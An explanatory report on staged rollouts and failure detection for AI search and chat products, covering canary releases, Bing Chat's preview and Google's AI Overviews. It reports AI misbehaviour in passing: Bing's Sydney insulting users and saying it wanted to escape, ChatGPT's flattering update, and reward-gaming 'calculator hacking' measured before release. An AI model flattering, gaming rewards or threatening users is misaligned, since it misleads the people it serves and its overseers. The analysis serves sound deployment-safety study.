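Once a product is in the news, people type in absurd questions to see what happens, as they did with the question about eating rocks, and take screenshots of the answers. A beta that ended a month earlier contains none of these questions. Google warns engineers that the mix of traffic at launch can differ substantially from the mix later on, and that some of its products drew 15 times the traffic it had predicted. Jones and colleagues note that beta data can partly correct for the difference between test questions and real ones, but not for changes over time.

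Wide release also attracts attackers. If a trick has a one-in-10,000 chance of getting forbidden instructions out of a model, the detection formula gives about a 1% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 10,000. Jones and colleagues modelled attackers who do not learn from failure, but real attackers do. Planting a page that misleads a thousand testers is hardly worth the effort, but planting one that reaches a national audience could be, so a beta with little manipulation gives little idea of how much will follow a launch.

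### Staged rollout

Engineers call the first step of a staged rollout a canary release. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines a canary as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change, which engineers evaluate before continuing the rollout. A small share of users or traffic (the canary) gets the new version, and the rest (the control) keeps the old one.

Engineers need a control group because other conditions also change during a release. If they only compare error rates before and after it, they may be comparing working days with a weekend. They also have to track the two groups separately. In Google's example, 5% of traffic goes to a broken version that fails on 20% of requests. The overall error rate is then only 1%, which could be mistaken for ordinary noise, but the 20% rate in the canary, the group using the new version, makes the fault obvious. The company pauses or withdraws the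 release if the canary's error rate differs too much from the control's. Otherwise it expands the release to a larger share of traffic.

Google describes a server update that starts on a few machines, then goes to one data centre, then to all of them, with a period of observation at each step. If the new version fails a step, the software rolls it back automatically. Google's tools for switching on features usually release them to between 1% and 10% of users before expanding further. For products built on language models, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends testing a change on 5% to 10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, and rolling it back if it passes fewer tests or users become less satisfied.

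Engineers also have to decide when to stop a test. A standard statistical test guarantees its false-alarm rate only if they run it once. Engineers waiting for results tend to look repeatedly, and each look is another chance to mistake random variation for a fault. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent looks, 14 looks would give a better than even chance of a false alarm. Looks at accumulating data overlap, so the real chance is lower, but it still rises with each look. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that developers at Netflix, where all three worked, repeatedly checked their tests in this way.

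Their solution was a sequential test, which requires stronger evidence so that the false-alarm rate holds no matter how often anyone checks the results. The test rejects the new version as soon as the data show that it is worse, and accepts it once any remaining difference is almost certainly smaller than a tolerance the engineers set beforehand. At Netflix, the test took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and about 65 seconds to detect a smaller fault that made videos slower to start. The older tests would have needed 30 minutes or more. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) applies the same idea to counts of events, such as errors or successful sign-ins.

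### Why crashes trip the alarm and confident errors do not

Netflix's alarm was fast because each device automatically sends a message when a video starts, so nobody has to notice the fault or complain. In the earlier formula, *r* is close to 100%. A search product can similarly record each answer it delivers, but the record is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. In both cases the page loads quickly, the server returns a success code, and the reader leaves.

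A canary release that handles 5% of a product's 100 million daily answers for 48 hours produces 10 million answers. A one-in-a-million fault would almost certainly appear, probably about ten times. But if readers report 1% of bad answers, the expected number of reports is 0.1, so the canary would most likely pass.

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) formally defines this problem as a system failing while every measurement its operators have in place stays within the normal range. Of 36 public incidents that Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The incidents come from sources such as court documents and regulatory filings, so they are weak evidence of how common silent failures are overall. The definition fits AI search well, because a confident error looks like a normal answer to the reader and registers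 as one on the server.

Readers' checking habits make the problem worse. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 24% said they rarely or never did it, and 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious. Errors that are hard to spot go unreported, and the researchers warn that people who wait for a suspicious result may also fail to check for them.

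Google's chapter on canary (limited) releases lists correctness among the metrics a team might track, then recommends error codes and response times for its example service, which is sensible because that service looks up prices. The first stage of a rollout usually relies on the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, but a language model can keep giving wrong answers without causing either. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) notes that research on canary releases deals with system and engagement metrics, and that few people have formally studied how well the method works for models whose data keep changing.

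Comparing a new version with a control group can also miss errors. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automatic service for judging canaries checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. If the old and new versions both get 9% of answers wrong, the new one passes. When a company launches AI answers for the first time, the control group sees only links, so it has no answers to compare. The company can still compare clicks and satisfaction, but a satisfied reader counts the same whether the answer was right or wrong.

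User satisfaction in a limited test can mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when an update made the model behind ChatGPT excessively flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but the company overruled them. The rollout finished on a Friday. The fault was clear by Sunday, and the full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The time between release and rollback is the delay term in the formula, and *N* is ChatGPT's whole audience. The same post says that OpenAI had used its hallucination tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches, and that it would start treating hallucination as a reason to block them.

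Anthropic had a slower failure that summer. A routing bug that appeared on 5 August 2025 sent about 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic caused many more requests to be misrouted, reaching 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) says the company normally tests changes on small canary groups, but its evaluations missed the decline that users were describing. Early complaints looked like normal variation, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The fix came on 4 September, a month after the bug appeared.

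Checking answers directly would close much of the gap, but small changes in the error rate take many answers to detect. To have an 80% chance of noticing that an update has raised the error rate from 9% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, a company would need to grade about 13,500 answers from each group. The total, about 27,000, is ten times as many as the journalists rated in the EBU and BBC study. Software can do the grading, but it also makes mistakes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) describes a system whose operators ran 4,286 automated tests, which kept passing during most of its silent failures. They added a language model to review each day's output, and it found real problems, including two of its own bugs. Having a person use the product like any other user was the most productive way to find failures, and the operators made this a weekly half-hour routine.

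### Testing on real questions without showing the answers

A company can also raise *n* without exposing anyone to the new system's answers. It copies real searches to the new system, generates answers and discards them while users see the old results. Google calls this teeing. A product that handles 100 million searches a day could produce the 3 million answers needed to test for a one-in-a-million fault in about 43 minutes. The company pays for the computing and has to find every error itself, because no reader sees the answers.

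In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested a related method at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final response and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model graded the new responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

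The predicted rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking, a way of gaming the training reward, would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses. After release, the rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, including tools whose results depend on outside conditions. Web search is one such tool, because a question replayed a month later can bring back different pages. Changes in what users asked mattered much less, though the study covered successive versions of a product that was already famous.

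## Bing Chat's limited preview and what its testers reported

Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023, and changed it ten days later because of problems they had run into. The replies that made the news, in which the chatbot insulted people and declared its love to a journalist, were easier to notice than a factual error such as a wrong museum date. A user in India had complained about similar behaviour eleven weeks before the launch.

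### A complaint on Microsoft's own forum

Microsoft began testing a chat feature code-named Sydney in India in late 2020. On 23 November 2022, a user there wrote on the company's support forum that Sydney "became rude" when the user compared it to a robot named Sofia. *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023), an article in Fortune, describes the exchange. When the user warned that they might report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that the user was "irrelevant and doomed". When the user mentioned sharing screenshots, it called them delusional or paranoid. Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those American users posted three months later.

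Semafor reports that the person answering questions on the forum asked whether the post was about Bing. It also quotes another user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. In *What did they know, and when did they know it?*, Marcus cites a similar complaint from 5 December. A reader's comment below the article links to a 2021 forum post that, according to the commenter, already mentioned a Bing chatbot called Sydney.

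Someone had therefore reported the fault, and reporting is the bottleneck in the detection formula. But the reports do not seem to have reached anyone who could act on them. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, claimed in February that Sydney had drawn no complaints of this kind in a year of use in several markets. According to Semafor, he then conceded that the analysis behind this claim seemed to have missed a few.

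### The first ten days

The new Bing combined Microsoft's search index with a language model from OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested billions of dollars. People applied for access through a waitlist. A week after the launch, Yusuf Mehdi, Microsoft's head of consumer marketing, said that multiple millions were waiting, and that the company was admitting more every day and testing with people in 169 countries. BetaNews' *Microsoft shares an update about the waitlist for the new Bing* reproduces his posts, which do not include the number of testers.

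Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had early access. In a two-hour conversation, the chatbot told him that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. The waitlist limited who could use the chatbot, but the newspaper put the story on its front page, where many more people could read about it.

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first seven days, that 71% of ratings on the AI answers were thumbs up. It admitted to problems with questions that need very recent data, such as live sports scores. For questions with a precise factual answer, such as a number from a financial report, it planned to send the model four times as much source material. It also said that in chat sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it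 into replies that were unhelpful or out of line with its intended tone.

Microsoft said such replies happen because a very long session can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes copies the user's tone. The company added that it took a lot of prompting to get such replies, so most people would never see one.

The 71% approval rate was not much use for finding errors or hostile conversations. Readers do not mark down errors they believe, and a few hostile conversations barely change an average over many ratings. Microsoft learned more from the testers who wrote about their experiences at length, and thanked them in its post, including those who had chatted for two hours.

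### How the session cap worked

On 17 February Microsoft limited each chat session to 5 turns and each person to 50 turns a day, with a turn being one question and one reply. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared its record of the conversation. According to Microsoft's data, the vast majority of people found what they wanted within 5 turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

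Clearing the context helps because the model uses the recent conversation to write each reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a paper on responsible AI last updated that April, lists this conversation as one of four inputs, along with the user's latest message, the top search results and the metaprompt, which is a set of standing instructions from Microsoft. The recent conversation grows with every turn. If the user has spent an hour asking the chatbot about its secret wishes, those messages are part of the input for its next reply. A cap of five turns keeps the conversation short, so the model has fewer old questions to confuse with the new one and less of the user's tone to copy.

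The cap is an unusual limit on access because it removes the condition that produces the fault without reducing the number of users. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 conversations have 4 turns and the other 10 have 25, and that 9% of all answers contain a factual error, the rate Oumi later measured for Google's AI Overviews.

| | No session cap | Cap of 5 turns | Cap of 5 turns, with long chats restarted |
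|---|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 4,210 | 4,010 | 4,210 |
| Answers after the 15th question of a session | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers with a factual error | 379 | 361 | 379 |

The session cap eliminates every answer given deep into a session, where the hostile replies occurred, but cuts factual errors by less than 5%. If the ten talkative users open new sessions to ask the rest of their questions, all the factual errors return but most of the hostile replies do not. Admitting half as many people from the waitlist would have halved both the factual errors and the hostile replies. The daily limit alone would not have stopped the hostile replies, because a person could have used all 50 turns in one conversation.

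Jordi Ribas, who led search and AI at Microsoft, wrote in a post on 21 February that long chats could lead to answers that were "less accurate" as well as wrong in tone, so the cap may have prevented somewhat more factual errors than the table shows. But many errors occurred without a long chat. According to the April paper, early evaluations suggested that unsupported statements were more common for certain topics, including calculations, company earnings, stock prices and exact dates, which people usually ask about in their first message.

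The claim that the cap would bother few people is a little weaker than it looks. If Microsoft counted questions and replies as separate messages, 50 messages make 25 turns, and the post gives no figure for conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the cap also cut off. The 1% could also be a large number of conversations. Microsoft later reported over half a billion chats in the product's first 90 days. If those chats were whole conversations and 1% of them reached 50 messages, that would be over 5 million conversations.

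The five-turn cap on sessions also meant Microsoft could not learn from its testers whether a new version behaved better at turn 20. The company had said it would explore expanding the caps, and it later raised them in steps. This amounted to a staged rollout by session length, since Microsoft could check after each increase whether the earlier problems had returned.

### Phased release on paper, and the end of the waitlist

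The April paper lists the waitlist first among its mitigations. Microsoft wrote that limiting access let it discover how people used and misused the product and try to fix problems before a broader release. Users had to sign in with a Microsoft account, which discouraged abuse and let the company act against people who broke its rules. Children's accounts could not sign up. The paper calls the session cap "limiting conversational drift".

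Microsoft had taken precautions besides the waitlist. It began exploring GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the new Bing, in the late summer of 2022 and worked with OpenAI to try to make it produce harmful output. A second team then attacked the Bing product itself before the preview opened. To measure harms at scale, specialists wrote templates for conversations that could turn harmful. One AI system played the user, and GPT-4 labelled the results using guidelines that the specialists refined until its labels largely agreed with human ones. The paper's examples of harm for these measurements are jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's rules), harmful content and ungrounded content. Sulking and declarations of love do not fit easily into any of these categories, which may be why this preparation did not prevent the February conversations.

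The paper describes conversational drift as something Microsoft learned "during the preview period". It does not mention the complaints from India.

On 4 May 2023 Microsoft ended the waitlist and moved the new Bing from Limited Preview to Open Preview. Anyone with a Microsoft account could now use it, so it was in effect generally available. Microsoft credited feedback from the preview with making this possible and said it was still working on misinformation. The announcement included figures for the number of chats and the growth of Bing's audience, but no error rate.

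### The India test and the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that should have reviewed a new model before even a small group of the public used it. Microsoft (2023) described the board in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit in October 2023. The two companies set up its processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold would need a review before its first release or before anyone built it into a further product. On a plain reading, a trial with real Bing users in one country counts as a release. The companies had used the process on several models, including GPT-4.

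It is disputed whether the India test went through this review. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. By his account, which was partly second-hand, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and the board did nothing to stop the wider rollout after learning of the tests through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this, saying that the India tests had used no OpenAI model and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the allegation as thin because it rested on what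 some employees believed.

Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. An independent OpenAI director learned of the test from an employee after a board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The Journal's article also cast doubt on the review process more generally. Altman had told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner found that it had approved only one, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #12*.

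In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they reported that OpenAI had advised against the India test, that Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, and that Tasha McCauley was the director who heard about it informally. A month later Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, cited the incident in court during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

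Madhyamam reports that Microsoft confirmed the use of GPT-4 in India after the New Yorker article appeared, which would reverse Shaw's denial, but the other accounts do not mention a confirmation. The accounts also differ on who was to blame. According to thezvi's commentary, Altman allowed Microsoft to run the test, while Madhyamam reports that Microsoft acted against OpenAI's advice and without telling OpenAI's leadership. The dates are easier to reconcile. Microsoft's statement that it began testing with "earlier models" in late 2020 is compatible with a switch to GPT-4 in 2022, and the April paper shows that Microsoft had the model by late summer of that year.

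GPT-4 was probably tested in India without review. Two newspapers and a magazine reported the test, and a former employee repeated the claim in court. These sources may not be fully independent, because several of the people speaking had worked together at OpenAI and could have heard the story from the same colleagues. Nobody has published a record showing which model wrote the replies of 23 November. If it was GPT-4, the India test had exposed the fault in the model that Microsoft was about to launch. If it was an older model, the complaint was still a warning about the same feature under the same code name, but Microsoft had more reason to hope that the new model would behave better.

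### Queues, defaults and the race with Google

The way Microsoft ran the waitlist suggests that it served purposes besides safety. Mehdi wrote that, "to optimize the initial experience", the company was giving priority to people who had made Bing their default search engine and Edge their default browser and had installed the Bing app. Microsoft also published instructions for moving up the queue.

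There is a decent case for the policy as test design, since people who use Bing for all their searches bring ordinary questions to it, while people who drop in out of curiosity mostly try to make it misbehave. But the policy also used scarce places to reward people for changing their settings, and a company choosing testers to find faults would have little reason to care whether they had the mobile app. By May, Microsoft was reporting that daily installs of the app had quadrupled since launch and that Bing had passed 100 million daily users, though it did not say how much of the growth came from the queue.

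A week after the launch, Mehdi reminded people that Microsoft had said from the start that it would expand access to millions of users in the coming weeks. The company had therefore announced the next stage before it had any results from the current one, although a staged rollout is meant to use those results to decide whether to expand.

Competition explains much of the hurry. Microsoft presented the launch as a challenge to Google, and Fortune (2023) quotes its hope that Google would have to "come out and show that they can dance". OpenAI's own success added pressure. According to a June 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Telecomlive, some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, while others argued that Bing could benefit from lessons from the public's use of ChatGPT. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*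 retells the same report, according to which OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of putting a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into its search engine. None of this proves that the launch came too early, but it does mean that decision-makers would have seen a two-month delay to read old complaints as a competitive disadvantage.

### Whether the preview worked

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Those who think the preview worked can point out that Microsoft had capped the length of conversations ten days after the launch, while millions of people were still waiting for access, and did not have to withdraw the product. In 2016 it had released a chatbot called Tay to everyone on Twitter, and had to take it offline within a day because it was posting racist messages. With Bing Chat, Microsoft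 controlled who had access and how long they could talk, so it could respond without shutting the service down.

Scott's remark is harder to accept as a defence of the February launch, because Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the lab and a user in India had described the fault on the company's website. Semafor's writer is lenient about executives who miss a few forum posts, but is bewildered that the company did not expect trouble after Tay and other chatbots had gone wrong. She also objects that Microsoft did not at first disclose its tests in India. If it had disclosed them in February, journalists and testers would have known to look for hostile replies, and perhaps to search the forum.

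The objection is stronger about detecting the problem than about containing it. Microsoft did not need thousands of Americans to find out that Sydney could become hostile. It may have needed them to learn how often this happened and after how many questions, which it had to know to choose a sensible cap. The preview provided the distribution of session lengths and the threshold of about 15 questions, whereas the forum posts contained only a few alarming examples. But Microsoft had been running the feature in India for two years and could have gathered the same numbers there if someone had connected the complaints to the logs.

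The February preview worked mainly because the fault was embarrassing enough to make the front page. A wrong earnings figure would have had to be reported the way the complaint from India was, on a support forum where the agent who replied did not recognise the product.

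## Withholding AI answers from some kinds of question

Google has mostly contained AI Overviews by limiting which questions get one, whereas Microsoft contained Bing Chat by limiting who could use it and how long they could talk. Anyone can search on Google, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) determines whether an AI answer appears above the links. Because AI Overviews are on by default and have no waitlist, this classifier is Google's main remaining way to limit exposure.

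### Where to set the threshold

A trigger rule can show an AI answer that turns out to be wrong or useless, and it can hold back one that would have helped. A stricter rule shows fewer bad answers and holds back more good ones. How strict it should be depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to the reader, compared with seeing only links, and a wrong answer costs the reader *h*. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, showing it gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*h* on average, which is positive only when:

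*p* > *h*/(*b* + *h*)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a 50% chance of being right is enough. If it does 999 times as much harm, as a wrong drug dose might, the answer needs a 99.9% chance. A single threshold for all searches would therefore be too lax for medicine or too strict for film trivia. The threshold also depends on how much a right answer adds to the ordinary results. When those results already answer the question, it adds almost nothing, and hardly any level of confidence justifies an AI answer.

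According to Xu and colleagues' summary of the rule Google has disclosed, Google shows an AI Overview when it expects the answer to add something to the ordinary results and has high confidence in the answer's quality, and it holds back on sensitive, explicit, fast-changing or dangerous topics. Google doesn't publish the thresholds or a list of the topics.

Researchers call a system that can decline to answer a selective classifier. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) defines it as a pair of functions, one that produces an answer and one that outputs 1 (answer) or 0 (stay silent), with an adjustable threshold that sets how often it answers. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) argues for reporting both, since a system can easily have a low error rate if it answers almost nothing.

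*Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) contains figures for this tradeoff, from a test in which some of the retrieved evidence was misleading. Accuracy was 52.6% when the system answered everything. It rose to 62.0% when the system declined the 20% of questions it was least sure of, and to 78.0% when it declined half. For 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| Questions answered | Right answers | Wrong answers |
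|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 526 | 474 |
| 800 | 496 | 304 |
| 500 | 390 | 110 |

Declining the first 200 questions removes 170 wrong answers and 30 right ones. Declining the next 300 removes 194 wrong answers and 106 right ones, so the share of right answers lost grows as more questions are declined. These gains came from a scoring model trained to judge whether the evidence was safe to rely on. When a standard relevance score was used instead, declining the least confident answers barely improved accuracy. Changing the threshold only helps if the score is related to whether the answer is right.

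Google seems to apply a second check after its model has written the answer. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) reports on 1,508 searches about pregnancy and baby care run in April 2025. AI Overviews were visible on 84% of them, but the code of the results pages contained another 157 that Google had hidden. About 16% of the hidden answers had little to do with the question, compared with 1% of the visible ones. Where the page also had a featured snippet, 31% of the hidden answers were consistent with it, compared with 67% of the visible ones. Many of the hidden answers contained anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. The filter therefore caught bad answers, but an outside audit can't show how many good ones Google also held back on searches where the code contained no overview.

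### The US launch and the rocks answer

Google first offered its AI answers to volunteers under a different name. In May 2024, at its developer conference, Google I/O, it renamed them AI Overviews and released them to everyone in the United States. They were still unavailable in the EU weeks later, according to heise online's *15 percent of hits*.

Despite Google's tests before the launch, users were sharing absurd answers within days. One recommended mixing an eighth of a cup of non-toxic glue into pizza sauce, and another claimed that the right rocks contain minerals that are good for the body. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* also describes answers that put gasoline in spaghetti and counted only 17 white American presidents. Google said that people had faked many of the screenshots, including ones about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars.

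Each step that produced the rocks answer was reasonable on its own. "How many rocks should I eat?" is phrased like an ordinary factual question, the kind most likely to trigger an AI Overview. Google's test samples of typical searches were unlikely to include one so odd. The data void left retrieval with little besides the satirical article, which may have looked like expert advice because it was on a geological software company's website. The model then reported the article accurately and linked to it, so the answer would have passed a check against its source.

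A check that might have worked is to count the serious pages on a question and show only links when there are too few. Google's changes went partly in that direction. It improved its detection of nonsensical queries, restricted AI Overviews on queries where they had not proved helpful, and tightened its rule for health queries. It also limited the model's use of satire, and of forum posts where they could mislead. For hard news, Google already aimed to show no AI Overviews.

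Journalists' coverage then filled the data void. Roytburg (2024), in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, reports that The Verge found that asking how much glue to put on pizza still produced the old recommendation, now with a link to a Business Insider article about the fiasco. When Fortune's reporters tried searches combining pizza, cheese and glue, no AI Overview appeared. Google may have decided that blocking the question was easier than correcting the answer.

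A void can also exist because an event has not happened yet. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" hours before the two boxers fought. An AI Overview named Jake Paul as the winner and linked several sources, but the only one that supported the claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. Nineteen months earlier, Google had announced its limits on satire and its caution about news.

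### How often AI Overviews appeared

The best-known measurements of Google's cutback come from BrightEdge, a company that tracks search results for marketers. Android Authority's *Evidence suggests Google scaled back AI Overview search results* (2024), summarising a WIRED report, says AI Overviews appeared in 27% of tracked searches just after Google I/O and 11% a few days later. WIRED dates the cut to before the ridicule began, and the share was still about 11% when Google published its explanation. TechRadar's *Is your search getting better?* reports a further fall to under 7% by the end of June.

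If that dating is right, Google reduced exposure by about three-fifths on its own initiative, which counts in its favour. The remaining answers still caused the scandal. The questions that became famous were so unusual that a broad cut in volume was unlikely to include them.

Google said BrightEdge's figures did not match its own data, but declined to publish that data. The objection has some merit, because a second BrightEdge series, cited by Roytburg, falls from 84% to 15%, and the two series cannot describe the same searches over the same weeks. The figures are better evidence that AI Overviews became less common than of how much. Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results* also reports BrightEdge's breakdown by subject. At launch, AI Overviews were most common on health searches, where mistakes do the most damage. They appeared on 63% of those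 searches, on 23% of shopping searches, and rarely on searches about restaurants or travel.

Coverage later grew again. In March 2025 Google said it would extend AI Overviews to "thousands more health topics", as BGR's *AI Overviews Will Show Even More Health Info In Google Search* reports. The clearest evidence of growth comes from Aral and colleagues, who measured an increase of more than half on identical US queries between 2024 and 2025. Later figures depend heavily on which searches the researchers chose. The highest comes from *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (2026), in which Google returned an AI Overview for 484 of 499 English queries and for at least 90% of queries on every topic.

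| Date | Searches tested | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, just after launch | BrightEdge's tracked searches | 27% |
| A few days later | BrightEdge's tracked searches | 11% |
| End of June 2024 | BrightEdge's tracked searches | under 7% |
| December 2025 | Trending searches (Grossman and colleagues) | 8.1% |
| December 2025 | Representative real searches (Grossman and colleagues) | 51.5% |
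| March–April 2026 | Trending searches (Xu and colleagues) | 13.7% |
| Published September 2026 | 499 chosen queries (*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*) | 97.0% |

The caution about news shows in trending searches, which are mostly about recent events. Grossman and colleagues got an AI Overview on only 4.8% of searches that had started trending within the past five days, compared with 12.7% of older ones. But the caution is uneven. Xu and colleagues found that the share of searches with an overview rose to 32.1% on 2 April 2026, the day NASA launched the Artemis II mission. One overview in their data described the mission as orbiting the Moon, though according to its sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

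Across the 19 subjects in the same audit, the rate of AI answers ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. Google treats both politics and health as sensitive, but the rate for politics was 7.5%, well below the average, while the rate for health was 26.6%, nearly double the average. Xu and colleagues also found no significant link between how often a subject triggers AI answers and how faithful those answers are to their sources, and conclude that subjects with few AI answers are not necessarily safer. This finding alone doesn't show that answers are being withheld badly, because a well-set rule would produce the same pattern. It would hold back more answers on subjects where the model often goes wrong, until the remaining answers were about equally reliable across subjects. A better criticism is that health answers need to be more reliable than others, because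 *h* is larger for health.

### Health answers after The Guardian's investigation

For an investigation published in January 2026, The Guardian showed charities and doctors AI Overviews on medical questions. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice* summarises the findings. One answer told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this advice "completely incorrect" and warned that following it could leave patients too unwell for treatment. Another answer listed the pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, and that the answers linked to reputable sources and advised readers to seek expert help.

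Within two weeks, AI Overviews had disappeared from two of the searches, one asking for normal liver blood test results and the other for normal liver function test results. Those answers had listed numbers without explaining that normal values vary with age, sex and other factors, so a reader with liver disease could have mistaken a worrying result for a healthy one. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) confirmed that both searches now showed short extracts from web pages instead. Google told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that many of them were not inaccurate.

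At first the block missed some reworded searches. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that "LFT reference range", a doctor's shorthand for the same question, still produced an AI Overview. A few hours after The Guardian pointed this out, the reworded searches no longer produced AI Overviews either, according to iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information*, though Google still offered to run them in AI Mode. AI Overviews on cancer and mental health stayed because Google considered their sources reputable.

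Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust welcomed the removal but complained that Google could "just shut off" one search result without dealing with health answers in general. Google had written in 2024 that it does not fix queries one by one but works on updates that help broad sets of them. Her complaint was fair, because the liver removal looked a lot like an individual fix. In November 2026 the charity, now called Liver UK (2026), signed an open letter asking the British government for safety standards for AI health information and monitoring of its effect on patients.

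Withholding AI Overviews also has drawbacks, which coverage of the removals mostly left out. A reader who doesn't get an AI Overview sees the ordinary results, often with a featured snippet at the top, and a snippet listing normal liver values may leave out the same context that the AI Overview did. In the pregnancy and baby-care searches that Hu and colleagues examined, 96.6% of AI Overviews were highly relevant to the question, compared with 88.7% of featured snippets. Both rarely advised seeing a doctor. Where the two appeared together, they contradicted each other in about a third of cases, and the audit didn't establish which was right. So it isn't clear that the liver searches are now safer, although the reader can at least judge a single page with a named author.

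Google removed another health feature around the same time. "What People Suggest", launched in March 2025 and gone by March 2026, used AI to summarise online discussions among people with a given condition, for example how people with arthritis exercise. Schoon, in *Google scraps 'What people suggest' feature*, quotes Google as saying that it had withdrawn the feature "months ago" to simplify the results page, and that the decision had nothing to do with quality or safety. Google said it had announced the change publicly, but the post it was referring to, from November 2025, mentioned only little-used features and did not name this one. Low use is a plausible reason, but outsiders cannot rule out a quiet safety rollback because Google published neither usage figures nor error rates.

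### Uneven blocking

Withholding AI answers arouses more suspicion when the subject is political. In autumn 2025 The Verge found that a search asking whether Donald Trump showed signs of dementia returned a notice that no AI Overview was available. Lubin, in *Google AI Overview appears to block results*, got the same notice for "is trump in cognitive decline", but the same question about Joe Biden produced a summary. AI Mode returned ten links for the Trump question and a written answer for the Biden one. Mint reports that The Verge also got an AI answer about Barack Obama. Google had agreed that week to pay $24.5 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over his suspended YouTube account, and some readers inferred a connection.

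The evidence for deliberate favour is weak. When Lubin repeated The Verge's search, the notice no longer appeared. MobileSyrup's *Google potentially hiding AI Overview searches about Trump’s mental state* reports no AI Overview for either president. Google said that its systems automatically determine where an AI response will be useful, that they are "not always 100 percent consistent", and that it may show only links on current events. A sitting president's health is more of a current event than a former president's, and a false statement about it would do more damage. A classifier based only on those two factors could produce the gap The Verge found.

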